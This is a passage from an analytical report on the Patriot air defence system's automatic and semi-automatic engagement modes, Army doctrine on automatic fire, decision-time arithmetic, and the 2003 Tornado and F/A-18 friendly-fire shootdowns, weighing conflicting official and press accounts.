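Hawley regards Patriot's semi-automatic mode as a modest development of Hawk, the older Army air defense missile system, and automatic mode as a much larger change. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the company had adapted the automatic engagement logic from Safeguard.

Safeguard, deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles. Once people authorized it to start, its computer largely ran the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to stop the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. There was little time to act, and commanders were willing to accept great risks.

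Patriot operates lower down, where its radar may detect friendly fighters, airliners, enemy aircraft and missiles together. Automatic software can handle a clear case quickly, but it may fail when an aircraft behaves unusually or the evidence is contradictory. Hawley believes the Army did not fully consider this difference when it gave Patriot an automatic mode.

Hawley's account of the origin rests on one engineer's remark, which Hawley repeated in print decades later. The account is plausible, and he was involved in Patriot studies during the system's development, but it does not establish how much of Safeguard's logic the contractor reused. His argument that the two systems faced different conditions does not depend on how much was reused.

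Hawley's main criticism of automatic mode is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". He argues that it has too few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the software's decision-making during an engagement. He thinks operators need to be able to guide the automation as the situation develops, as well as start and stop it.

The controls in FM 44-15-1 allowed some middle ground between semi-automatic and automatic operation. A battalion could forbid automatic fire in some zones, lengthen the override time, or adjust the range at which a battery would engage. But most of these settings apply to an area or to many targets at once, and people usually choose them before they know which track will be difficult.

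Once a track is in the queue, the operator can relabel it, hold it or order an early shot, but these controls mainly change the outcome for that track. The software treats a track that has barely collected enough points for a hostile label much like one with overwhelming evidence against it. None of the controls described in the manual lets an operator set the software to engage clear cases and require approval for borderline ones. The Tight status comes closest, since it leaves unknown tracks to the crew, but it does not protect a friendly aircraft that the software has already labelled hostile.

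Aegis gives a captain more intermediate options than Patriot does, because each doctrine statement can set its own level of automation. In 2003, Patriot commanders improvised an extra safeguard by holding launchers on standby, which let a battery stay in automatic mode without being able to fire.

### A separate mode for ballistic missiles

From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. Hawley criticizes the automatic mode but accepts that this task needed more automation than the semi-automatic mode provided. A person could still decide whether to allow an engagement, but could not manage all its technical steps in the time available.

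By 1997 the U.S. Army was describing a separate automatic engagement mode for tactical ballistic missiles. It told units to use this mode because operators had very little time to decide after the software classified a track as a ballistic missile. With this mode, a crew no longer had to choose one level of automation for every threat.

Under the Army's 1997 guidance, batteries in a defense designed only against ballistic missiles were to engage aircraft only when a higher authority directed them to, and only if this did not interfere with missile defense. Such a battery could therefore respond automatically to an incoming missile but need an order before firing at an aircraft.

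This arrangement automates engagements more when time is shortest and keeps people more involved when friendly aircraft are at risk. It also makes the software's first classification more important. If the system mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, or creates a false missile track near an aircraft, it may use the faster procedure, which skips the approval normally required to engage an aircraft. An operator would then have to notice the mistake and stop the shot before it reached the aircraft.

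The radar also needs different settings for ballistic missiles and aircraft. The Army advised battalions protecting particular sites to put at least two-thirds of their batteries in a ballistic missile search mode, but said a third or fewer could be enough to defend a wider area. This mode shortens the range at which the radar detects aircraft, so the crew may have less time to identify one that is approaching.

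### Later software and a new command system

Hawley reports that after the 2003 accidents, the Army added more oversight to Patriot's engagement decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But he wrote in 2017 that tests of software upgrades still produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not practiced. He does not describe the new software in enough detail to show whether it gave operators more control points in automatic mode.

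The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects sensors and launchers through a shared command network. The Army first planned it to control a replacement for Patriot whose radar would cover every direction. *Northrop's battle command system for Poland primes production pump* (Judson, 2023) reported that the Army later expanded the project to include other weapons. Poland ordered Patriot with IBCS before the US Army had fielded the new system and was due to become its first operational user. In March 2023, an executive at Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, expected the Polish equipment to be online by the end of that summer.

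Judson reported on production and delivery, not on how the engagement modes would work under IBCS. Connecting more sensors could still affect operators' decisions. A second radar might show that a supposed missile is a false track, giving the crew a reason to stop an engagement. It could also expose them to unfamiliar errors, because they may have to judge a track from a radar they do not operate and cannot easily check.

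## When does doctrine call for automatic fire?

Doctrine, meaning official guidance on how to fight, has called for Patriot to fire automatically mainly against ballistic missiles and for Aegis to do so mainly against large attacks. Guidance on whether Patriot should fire automatically at aircraft has shifted since the 1980s.

### Patriot from 1984 to the Gulf War

Patriot had an automatic mode before the Army had settled whether crews should use it. Hawley recalls that some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal way of fighting. The studies he worked on suggested that it shouldn't be, at least for aircraft, because the software was too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases. He writes that when units first received Patriot in January 1984, the Army's tactical guidance was not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software partly because it might be useful in some Cold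 War situations.

By 1987, however, the Army's manual FM 44-15-1 called automatic engagement the preferred mode, though it left the choice in practice to each unit's procedures. Supporters of automatic mode may have won the argument by then. Or the manual may have described how the Army hoped to fight a mass Soviet air raid, while units in peacetime kept to the earlier rule. Hawley wrote about the 1984 instruction 33 years later and cites no document for it, so it is hard to tell when or how completely the guidance changed.

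Both instructions were about aircraft, since Patriot could not yet engage ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, crews first used automatic mode in combat against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. He also mentions anecdotal reports that the system misclassified or misidentified tracks in automatic mode and nearly caused fratricide.

Hawley writes that the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it grew complacent about the automatic mode. But firing at Scuds could not answer his objection that the software would mishandle ambiguous aircraft. Automatic mode may have launched the missiles in time, but how many intercepted Scuds is disputed. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, quotes the MIT physicist Theodore Postol, a leading critic of Patriot's record, as putting the intercept rate at "possibly even 0%".

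In 1992 Hawley urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, and explained why in a working paper. By his account, he "got nowhere". The Army Research Laboratory published a version of the paper in 2005, after the fratricides of the Iraq war.

### What the manuals of 1997 and 2002 covered

In the public manuals issued after the Gulf War, the first clear instruction to fight automatically dates from 1997 and applies only to tactical ballistic missiles (TBMs). The U.S. Army told Patriot battalions to "fight in the automatic TBM engagement mode." This is one of eight guidelines for planning a defense against such missiles, and others advise overlapping the batteries' coverage and placing them close to what they protect. The manual's guidelines for defense against aircraft, a few pages earlier, cover where to point the radars and give no instruction about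 modes.

The Army issued a new manual, FM 3-01.85, in 2002. Kahn and colleagues, in a report for the Georgetown research center CSET, write that Army guidance from that year made automatic engagement Patriot's "default". They give ballistic missiles as one example, which suggests a broader rule. But the only sentence they quote in support is about targets that the system has classified as ballistic missiles. That sentence is the same as the 1997 manual's explanation of its instruction, except that it says "user" instead of "operator", so the Army most likely kept the instruction without widening its scope. The quotation supports a default for ballistic missiles but is weak evidence of one for aircraft.

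In practice, the Army may have used automatic mode more than the written guidance called for. CSET also cites a 2005 review in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Army preferred automatic mode because it let the system operate faster.

A battery might also have had fewer people supervising it than usual. *Force-Projection Operations*, the fourth chapter of the 2002 manual, describes a minimum package of one control station, one radar and two launchers for the first hours of a conflict. The 1997 manual had already allowed for batteries on a missile defense mission arriving before their battalion's control station. Such a battery could have followed the instruction to fight automatically without a battalion crew to compare its tracks with anyone else's.

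### Current guidance, and the Navy's practice

FM 3-01, the U.S. Army's (2020) general manual on air and missile defense, organizes its guidance by level of command, from the theater headquarters down to the platoon, while earlier editions organized it by weapon. This structure puts more emphasis on who controls fire than on how to set a particular console. Under FM 3-01, control of Army air defense fire follows the directives of the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, and the authorities delegated from that commander. The Army wrote the manual for large-scale combat in a "highly contested air domain", a kind of threat that it said its forces had not faced in twenty-five years.

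*Joint Publication 3-01*, the equivalent manual for all the services, replaced a 2012 edition and expanded the definitions of engagement zones. These are blocks of airspace in which one kind of weapon, such as fighters or ground-based missiles, is normally responsible for engaging threats. Even if a Patriot battery can reach an aircraft in the fighters' zone, the fighters are normally responsible for engaging it.

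In the most recent public statement on automatic mode, the Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that the Army has stopped using it. The report does not make fully clear whether this includes the separate automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If it does, a person now orders every American Patriot shot. If not, the change mainly affects shots at aircraft. Other countries that operate Patriot can set their own rules.

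Captain Galluch told Scharre that Aegis crews left their weapons statements inactive on routine patrol and kept Auto-Special mainly for saturation attacks. The Army's 1997 guidance instead based the decision on the type of target, so a Patriot battery would respond automatically to a single Scud on an otherwise quiet night. Galluch gave more weight to the number of incoming threats and whether the ship expected a fight.

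### Orders that can forbid a shot

A crew can lack permission to fire at a track that is hostile, within range and at the top of the queue. Rules of engagement set out when forces may shoot, including what evidence is enough to treat an aircraft as hostile. Engagement authority is the power to order or permit the shot, which commanders can keep at a high level or delegate as far down as the battery.

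Weapons control status (Free, Tight or Hold) is the order crews can most directly enter into Patriot's software. Even under Hold, crews may fire in self-defense or on a formal order.

Patriot belongs to the Army, but the Air Force generally controls when it may fire. In 1997 the U.S. Army told Patriot units to expect "tight centralized control" whenever friendly air forces had the advantage, because most of the aircraft overhead would then be friendly. The Army said rules of engagement for enemy aircraft had to be clearly defined and widely distributed during fast-moving operations, but it called the rules for enemy missiles "less critical".

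Hawley reports that during the 2003 war the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and that in 2017 it still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. He considers this impractical against ballistic missiles because units may not have time to ask for permission.

In a hypothetical case, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is tracking an aircraft 50 kilometers away. The software has labelled it hostile and the status is Tight, so the software's own checks allow a shot. However, the theater's rules of engagement require a second source to confirm that an aircraft is hostile, and only an Air Force controller may authorize fire. The battery has received neither confirmation nor authorization, so the software is about to take a shot that the crew is not allowed to take.

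As the Army described it in 1987, the software can apply a weapons control status or restricted zone that someone has entered, but not an order that reached the crew only by radio. To obey the controller's order, the crew would have to stop the software themselves, for example by switching to semi-automatic mode. So a commander who withholds engagement authority also needs to make sure that crews choose matching settings.

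In 1997 the Army distinguished two ways of controlling an air battle. Positive control uses radar, electronic identification and communications to identify and direct aircraft as they fly. Procedural control relies on arrangements made beforehand, such as corridors and times when friendly aircraft may pass. Forces normally use both. The Army warned that losing air superiority would make positive control harder, and that units falling back on procedures must not "make bad situations worse by causing fratricide". Automatic identification relies partly on the same corridors and zones, so it also carries a risk of fratricide.

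### A time budget for one missile

The usual case for automatic fire is that people are too slow. A rough sum shows when that is true.

In a class presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli gives a flight time of three to four minutes for the Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi ballistic missile. Bertuccelli allows 20 seconds to detect the launch and another 20 to select a launcher and send data to the interceptor. In between, the officer needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, look at the predicted impact point and check the target's identity.

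The example below uses those figures where they exist, including the shorter flight time of three minutes. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions, not Patriot specifications. In the first case, satellites or distant radars report the launch. In the second, the battery receives no outside warning, and its own radar first detects the missile 90 seconds before impact.

| Step | Early warning | Late detection | Source of the number |
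|---|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 180 seconds | 90 seconds | Bertuccelli; assumed |
| Detecting the launch | −20 | Already past | Bertuccelli |
| Classifying the track | −10 | −10 | Assumed |
| Selecting a launcher and sending data | −20 | −20 | Bertuccelli |
| Interceptor's flight | −20 | −20 | Assumed |
| Margin, so that the hit comes before impact | −10 | −10 | Assumed |
| **Left for a person** | **100 seconds** | **30 seconds** | |

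Early warning leaves ample time for even the slowest check in Bertuccelli's range, while late detection leaves time for a quick check but not a careful one. A four-minute flight would add a minute with early warning but nothing with late detection, because the available time then starts only when the radar detects the missile. Early warning also has to be good enough for the crew to act on. A report that a missile has been launched somewhere helps them prepare, but they still need a track before they can judge that particular shot.

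If the crew must call a higher headquarters for permission and the call takes 25 seconds, only 5 of the 30 seconds remain. Reserving time for a second interceptor in case the first misses would take at least another 20 seconds. Hawley's complaint about Air Force approval is therefore convincing for the late case but much less so for the early one. A commander can also avoid the call by delegating authority over ballistic missiles in advance while keeping authority over aircraft at a higher level.

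### Does speed make automatic mode necessary?

A single ballistic missile moves too fast for people to do the technical steps by hand, but the software can do them and still wait for a person to approve the launch. By the calculation above, there is time for that approval if the track appears early enough, so speed is a weaker reason to automate the decision to fire than to automate the technical steps.

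The number of incoming missiles changes this more than their speed does. Suppose several missiles are due to land at the same moment, the software handles their other steps in parallel, and one officer checks them in turn. At 10 seconds each, the officer can check ten in the early-warning case and three in the late one. At 60 seconds each, the officer can check one in the early-warning case and none in the late one. If there are more missiles than the officer can check, requiring separate approval for each means letting some through. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts automatic fire in this situation. He also warns that operators who trust the automation too little may hold it back during a saturation attack, when it needs freedom to act.

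As a middle ground between automatic fire and approving each engagement, an officer could approve firing on a whole group of missiles that came from the same launch area at the same time. That would save time, but any false track in the group would be approved too.

The stakes provide a separate argument for firing quickly at suspected missiles. Bertuccelli compares the thousands of deaths that a missed missile might cause with the fewer than ten in a friendly aircraft shot down by mistake. Let *s* be the lives saved on average by firing when the missile is real, and *c* the lives lost on average by firing when it is not. Firing then saves lives overall if the probability that the missile is real is greater than

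*c* / (*c* + *s*)

If *s* is 1,000 and *c* is 2, firing makes sense at any probability above about 0.2 percent. Those values might fit a chemical warhead aimed at a city. For a conventional warhead aimed at a thinly populated area, *s* might be only 3, which raises the threshold to 40 percent. If an airliner is also nearby and a mistaken shot would kill 200 people on average, the threshold is above 98 percent. A commander who chooses automatic fire for every suspected missile is in effect assuming numbers like the first set. Those numbers justify firing on thin evidence whether a person or the system gives the order, so they favor automatic mode only if a person would respond too late or hesitate too long.

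A single aircraft usually leaves more time. If the radar detects one 100 kilometers from the defended site, approaching at 250 meters per second, it will arrive in 400 seconds. Suppose classification and launch preparation take 30 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 60. Requiring the hit at least 20 kilometers out takes away another 80. That leaves 230 seconds, enough to query the aircraft again, call other units and ask for permission. These numbers are invented too, but they would have to be badly wrong before speed alone justified automatic fire.

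A low aircraft that comes out from behind hills is a harder case. If the radar first detects it at 25 kilometers, it will arrive in 100 seconds. With the same 30 seconds of preparation, a 20-second interceptor flight and a hit at least 5 kilometers out, a person has 30 seconds to decide, just as in the late missile case. Speed is a stronger reason for automatic fire here, but an allied aircraft with a broken IFF transponder might appear in exactly the same way, and those 30 seconds are the last opportunity to find that out. An anti-radiation missile leaves even less time because it can fly much faster than the aircraft that launched it.

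A similar distinction applies to Aegis. The manual shot in Galluch's simulator took well under a minute, so a person may still have time to decide whether to fire at a single approaching cruise missile. A real crew would also need time to identify it.

Patriot's designers originally wanted automatic mode for mass raids by aircraft, which are also the hardest case to judge. Operators may have too many tracks to approve one by one. But such a raid probably means that the enemy has at least challenged friendly control of the air and may have hit command centers. The U.S. Army warned in 1997 that under those conditions the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft is "greatly magnified". Friendly fighters would be taking off, fighting and returning damaged through the same airspace. The software would be most likely to mislabel aircraft in these conditions, and the crew would have the least time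 to check its labels.

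## What happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. In both shootdowns, the Patriot crews' screens showed an incoming missile. There is good evidence that the system launched automatically at the F/A-18, but much weaker evidence that it did so at the Tornado.

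The batteries were in Iraq and neighboring countries to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, reports that the batteries had no general mission to shoot at aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

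Iraq's aircraft stayed on the ground, so any aircraft a Patriot fired at was almost certain to be friendly. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that almost any aircraft in the sky had to be "either ours or British".

### The Tornado, March 23

The Tornado, tail number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23. Some accounts give the date as March 22 because it was before midnight in Greenwich time.

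The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent toward the base. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed a missile coming directly at the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF query. The crew launched a missile, which struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

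The Tornado's flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and limited to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified. The two figures are compatible because the three minutes include the missile's flight, but neither source breaks them down further.

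The tactical control officer in the battery's control station was best placed to stop the shot. According to The Cove, this officer had the authority to engage but no source of information beyond the system itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly. For example, they might have learned that it was flying with another aircraft whose IFF was working.

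Two IFF modes should have protected the Tornado. A correct Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during its mission. The Board thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

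The Board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but their absence may have mattered less than this implies. A power failure that stopped the Tornado's Mode 4 replies could also have stopped its Mode 1 replies, in which case the codes would not have helped.

Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with another Patriot battery, heard that soldiers at first blamed the Tornado's crew. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) also cites press accounts that the airmen had failed to turn on their IFF. The Board rejected this explanation. It found that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had not turned the equipment off, deliberately or by accident.

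Riggs's Army sources told him that the battery's radar had shown the Tornado as a cruise missile, but elsewhere in the article he calls it a ballistic missile. The Board's account is more reliable on this point because the Board had witness statements from both countries, the wreckage and the flight recorder.

Investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but criticized the rules themselves as too weak to protect a mislabeled friendly aircraft. It also listed Patriot's firing doctrine, its training, and an approach route planned without regard to the Patriot batteries' locations as contributing factors.

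### Was the Tornado shot automatic?

No public account by an official inquiry states which engagement mode the battery was in. The British summary describes the battery as "operating autonomously", which could be mistaken for a statement of the mode. A trade magazine, FlightGlobal (2004), changed this to "operating in autonomous mode", which sounds even more like the name of an engagement mode.

In the British summary, however, the phrase appears in a passage about communications. The Ministry of Defence explains that the battery lacked its communications equipment, had only an indirect link to its battalion and could not see the wider air picture. It also suggests that "autonomous operations without voice and data connections" may have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. The ministry never connects the word to the software firing without approval. FlightGlobal also attributes the "autonomous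 mode" to the missing equipment, and The Cove uses "autonomous" and "independent" interchangeably. The word almost certainly means that the battery was working apart from its battalion, which it could do in either semi-automatic or automatic mode.

The other evidence about the mode is indirect:

| Account | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | The crew launched the missile after having about a minute to decide. | A person ordered the shot. |
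| Defense Science Board | Patriot's operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic". | Many batteries used automatic mode, but this one may not have. |
| Hawley | After the Tornado was lost, putting launchers on standby let the system "remain in automatic engagement mode". | Batteries were already using automatic mode, perhaps including this one. |
| FlightGlobal | The system was "in autonomous mode" because of its communications. | Nothing about who ordered the shot. |

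The British wording fits semi-automatic mode best, because the Board wrote about what would have happened if the crew "had delayed firing". In semi-automatic mode, the crew could have delayed by doing nothing, but in automatic mode they would have had to intervene. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, also describes the crew launching the missile, but McCarthy took his account of the events largely from the British summary, so it is not independent evidence.

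All these accounts could be true if the battery was using Patriot's separate automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, the software would have fired by itself at a track it had classified as a ballistic missile, but firing at an anti-radiation missile might still have required an operator's order. This is an inference, and the public record does not show how the 2003 software treated anti-radiation missiles in that mode. Alternatively, the battery may have been in full automatic mode and the British summary may have described the launch loosely. But on the available evidence, a person probably ordered the shot at a target the software had misidentified.

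### The F-16, March 24

A day later, according to most accounts, an F-16 pilot flying about 30 miles south of Najaf received a warning that a ground radar was tracking the plane. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which disabled a Patriot radar but hurt nobody. The aircraft was an F-16CJ "Wild Weasel", a version used to attack air defenses, according to Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*.

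The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had locked onto the F-16 "in preparation for firing a missile". No published official finding supports this. A Patriot radar tracks many aircraft that the battery will not fire at, so a cockpit warning that a radar is tracking the plane does not show that the battery is about to fire. Patriot was not generally tasked with shooting at aircraft, so the software would probably have had to misclassify the F-16 before firing at it. No public record shows how the software classified the plane.

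Only StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) describes the battery's mode. It claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the consoles to approve or stop a shot. That would be the most extreme case of automatic operation in the war. However, no other account confirms the claim, and StrategyPage is a military news website whose short report appeared three months after the event.

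The pilot is the only person known to have decided to fire in this incident. The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar was American, according to an article on the website Trench Art. The Defense Science Board likewise describes a US aircraft firing at what its pilot believed was an enemy missile system. Trench Art also quotes another pilot, who flew F-16s, complaining that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and adding that they now had one fewer radar to do it with.

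### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. A launcher on standby cannot fire until someone returns it to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" at each target before a missile could launch.

This let the software keep classifying and ranking targets at full speed while people controlled the final step. The key on an Aegis ship does something similar.

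The effect of making the launchers ready depended on which mode the batteries were in, so anyone giving that order needed to know the mode. An operator still had to order the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, readying the launchers removed the last obstacle to a launch if the software had already picked a target.

### The F/A-18, April 2

Just after midnight on April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of them. Army intelligence had predicted heavy missile attacks in the area, possibly with chemical warheads.

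The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the Navy jet shootdown. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. The matching reports made the operators at all three sites more confident. The command center then ordered the launch of two missiles, according to the summary.

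Riggs identifies the second battery as Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the unit he had been embedded with. He had left by then and relied on unnamed sources for this part of his account. They told him the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point at Echo's position. The track looked more credible than any of the false ones the crew had seen.

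Riggs and Hawley describe the order differently from Central Command. In Riggs's account, an officer at the command center told Echo to bring its launchers up, which started an automated launch of two missiles. Hawley quotes the order as "Bring your launchers to ready" and attributes it to the battalion's tactical director. By his account, the director only wanted the batteries prepared, and either did not know or forgot under pressure that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

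Putting the accounts together gives this sequence:

1. The batteries are in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but their launchers are on standby.
2. A track appears that the software classifies as a ballistic missile, and other Patriot units seem to confirm it.
3. The tactical director orders the launchers to ready, intending to decide about firing afterwards.
4. The software already has a target and now has a launcher it can use, so it fires.
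5. The missiles search for a ballistic missile, and White's aircraft is in their path.

The officer could have kept the second look by having the batteries switch to semi-automatic mode before they readied their launchers, so that the crew would have had to order the shot separately. Under the original Patriot design, an override time could also delay an automatic launch, but it might not have helped. If the countdown ran while the launchers were on standby, it could have expired before the order to ready them came. Public accounts do not show whether the ballistic missile mode had such a delay in 2003.

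Central Command's summary can be read as describing a deliberate order to fire. It may instead be describing the effect of an order to ready the launchers, since Hawley himself calls that order "tantamount to an order to engage". His account is persuasive because he studied the classified inquiry reports for an Army review in 2004, and because Riggs had reported the order to ready the launchers before Central Command published its findings. But the evidence that the officer did not mean to fire comes mainly from Hawley, who published it 14 years after the event.

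### Who could have stopped the second shot?

Several people had a chance to prevent the launch at the F/A-18. The tactical director could have left the launchers on standby or checked the batteries' mode. Echo's operators could have put a hold on the track or switched modes before carrying out the order. After launch, the crew could still have aborted the missiles.

No public account gives how many seconds the crew had. Riggs writes that the crew could have opened a display of the target's flight data to see whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check.

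Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time to decide when the symbol for White's wingman changed on its screen from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha received an order to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The wingman survived. If this account is right, similar false labels led to one death and one near miss on the same night, and the battery with more time made the better decision.

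The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not shoot. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

The inquiries treated the people involved differently. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. He considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but the investigation's public summary did not specify them. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The board's recommendation may have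 gone no further.

### A false track or a misread aircraft?

The sources also disagree about what the software got wrong. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board and Central Command give much the same account. In 2017, Hawley instead described a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor then found the nearby F/A-18 with its own seeker.

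The difference affects what an alert operator could have noticed. If the software mislabeled a real aircraft, the flight data might have shown that the target was too slow to be a missile. If it created a false track, its data could have looked like a missile's, and an operator might have needed evidence from another kind of sensor, or some other reason to doubt the track. Alpha's decision suggests that flight data could reveal a problem in at least some cases.

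In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. The computers could then have created false targets and associated them with real aircraft nearby. This is an outside interpretation, but it is broadly consistent with Hawley's mention of interference. If Postol is right, reports of the same missile from two batteries were not necessarily independent evidence, since the interference could have affected both.

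Interference probably does not explain the Tornado shootdown, because the aircraft's own descent matched the software's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, also concludes that false tracks were not relevant to the Tornado or F-16 incidents.

Soldiers had seen similar problems before the invasion. While Riggs was with the battalion in Kuwait, a missile symbol appeared on the command center's screens, and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also reported false tracks. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, confirms that Patriot units in different parts of the region did not share information about these problems.

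Investigators had limited evidence about the F/A-18 shootdown. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

### The restrictions that followed

After the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to Trench Art. They also told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which they considered more reliable than Mode 4. The ban was meant to make sure that a person approved each launch, and the IFF change gave crews a better chance of recognizing friendly aircraft.

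The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. Patriot units did not fire again in the war. This is weak evidence that the restrictions worked, because there were also no more ballistic missiles to engage.

The inquiries also recommended longer-term changes. The British Board's reviewing commander wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. By December 2004, the Army had added satellite radios at battalion level and improved the software for classifying objects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

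### Two fratricides in eleven engagements

According to the most widely used count, from Hawley's 2007 report, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two (18 percent) were fratricides.

*Machine Failing* gives a higher figure of three in 12, or 25 percent, because it includes the F-16 incident. That incident was friendly fire involving a Patriot, but no public account shows that the Patriot fired, so two in 11 is the better measure of how often Patriot shot at the wrong target.

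Other ways of counting give very different results. Two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition sorties is about one in 20,000, although many of those flights may never have come within range of a Patriot. The result also depends on what counts as one engagement. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests that crews fired at least 15 volleys, some perhaps at the same target.

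Even if 11 is the right number, it is too small to give a precise rate. Suppose every engagement had the same independent probability *p* of being a fratricide. The probability of exactly *k* fratricides in 11 engagements would be

C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*)

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 11 engagements are fratricides. An exact 95 percent confidence interval leaves out values of *p* that would make a result this high, or this low, very unlikely. If *p* were 2.3 percent, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of two or more fratricides. If it were 51.8 percent, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of two or fewer. The interval therefore runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent. The rival count of three in 12 gives about 5 to 57 percent, so the two intervals overlap almost completely.

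The calculation also simplifies the evidence, because the engagements were not independent trials under the same conditions. Commanders changed the procedures after the Tornado was shot down, and the same kind of software fault could affect several batteries. If Alpha Battery had fired at White's wingman and hit, the count would have been three in 12.

The rate also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 percent, but the same number of allied airmen would have died. The 18 percent figure also cannot show whether automatic mode was more dangerous than semi-automatic mode. That comparison would require knowing the mode used in each of the 11 engagements, and the public record does not establish it even for the Tornado.

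## Why did Patriot crews not stop the wrong shots?

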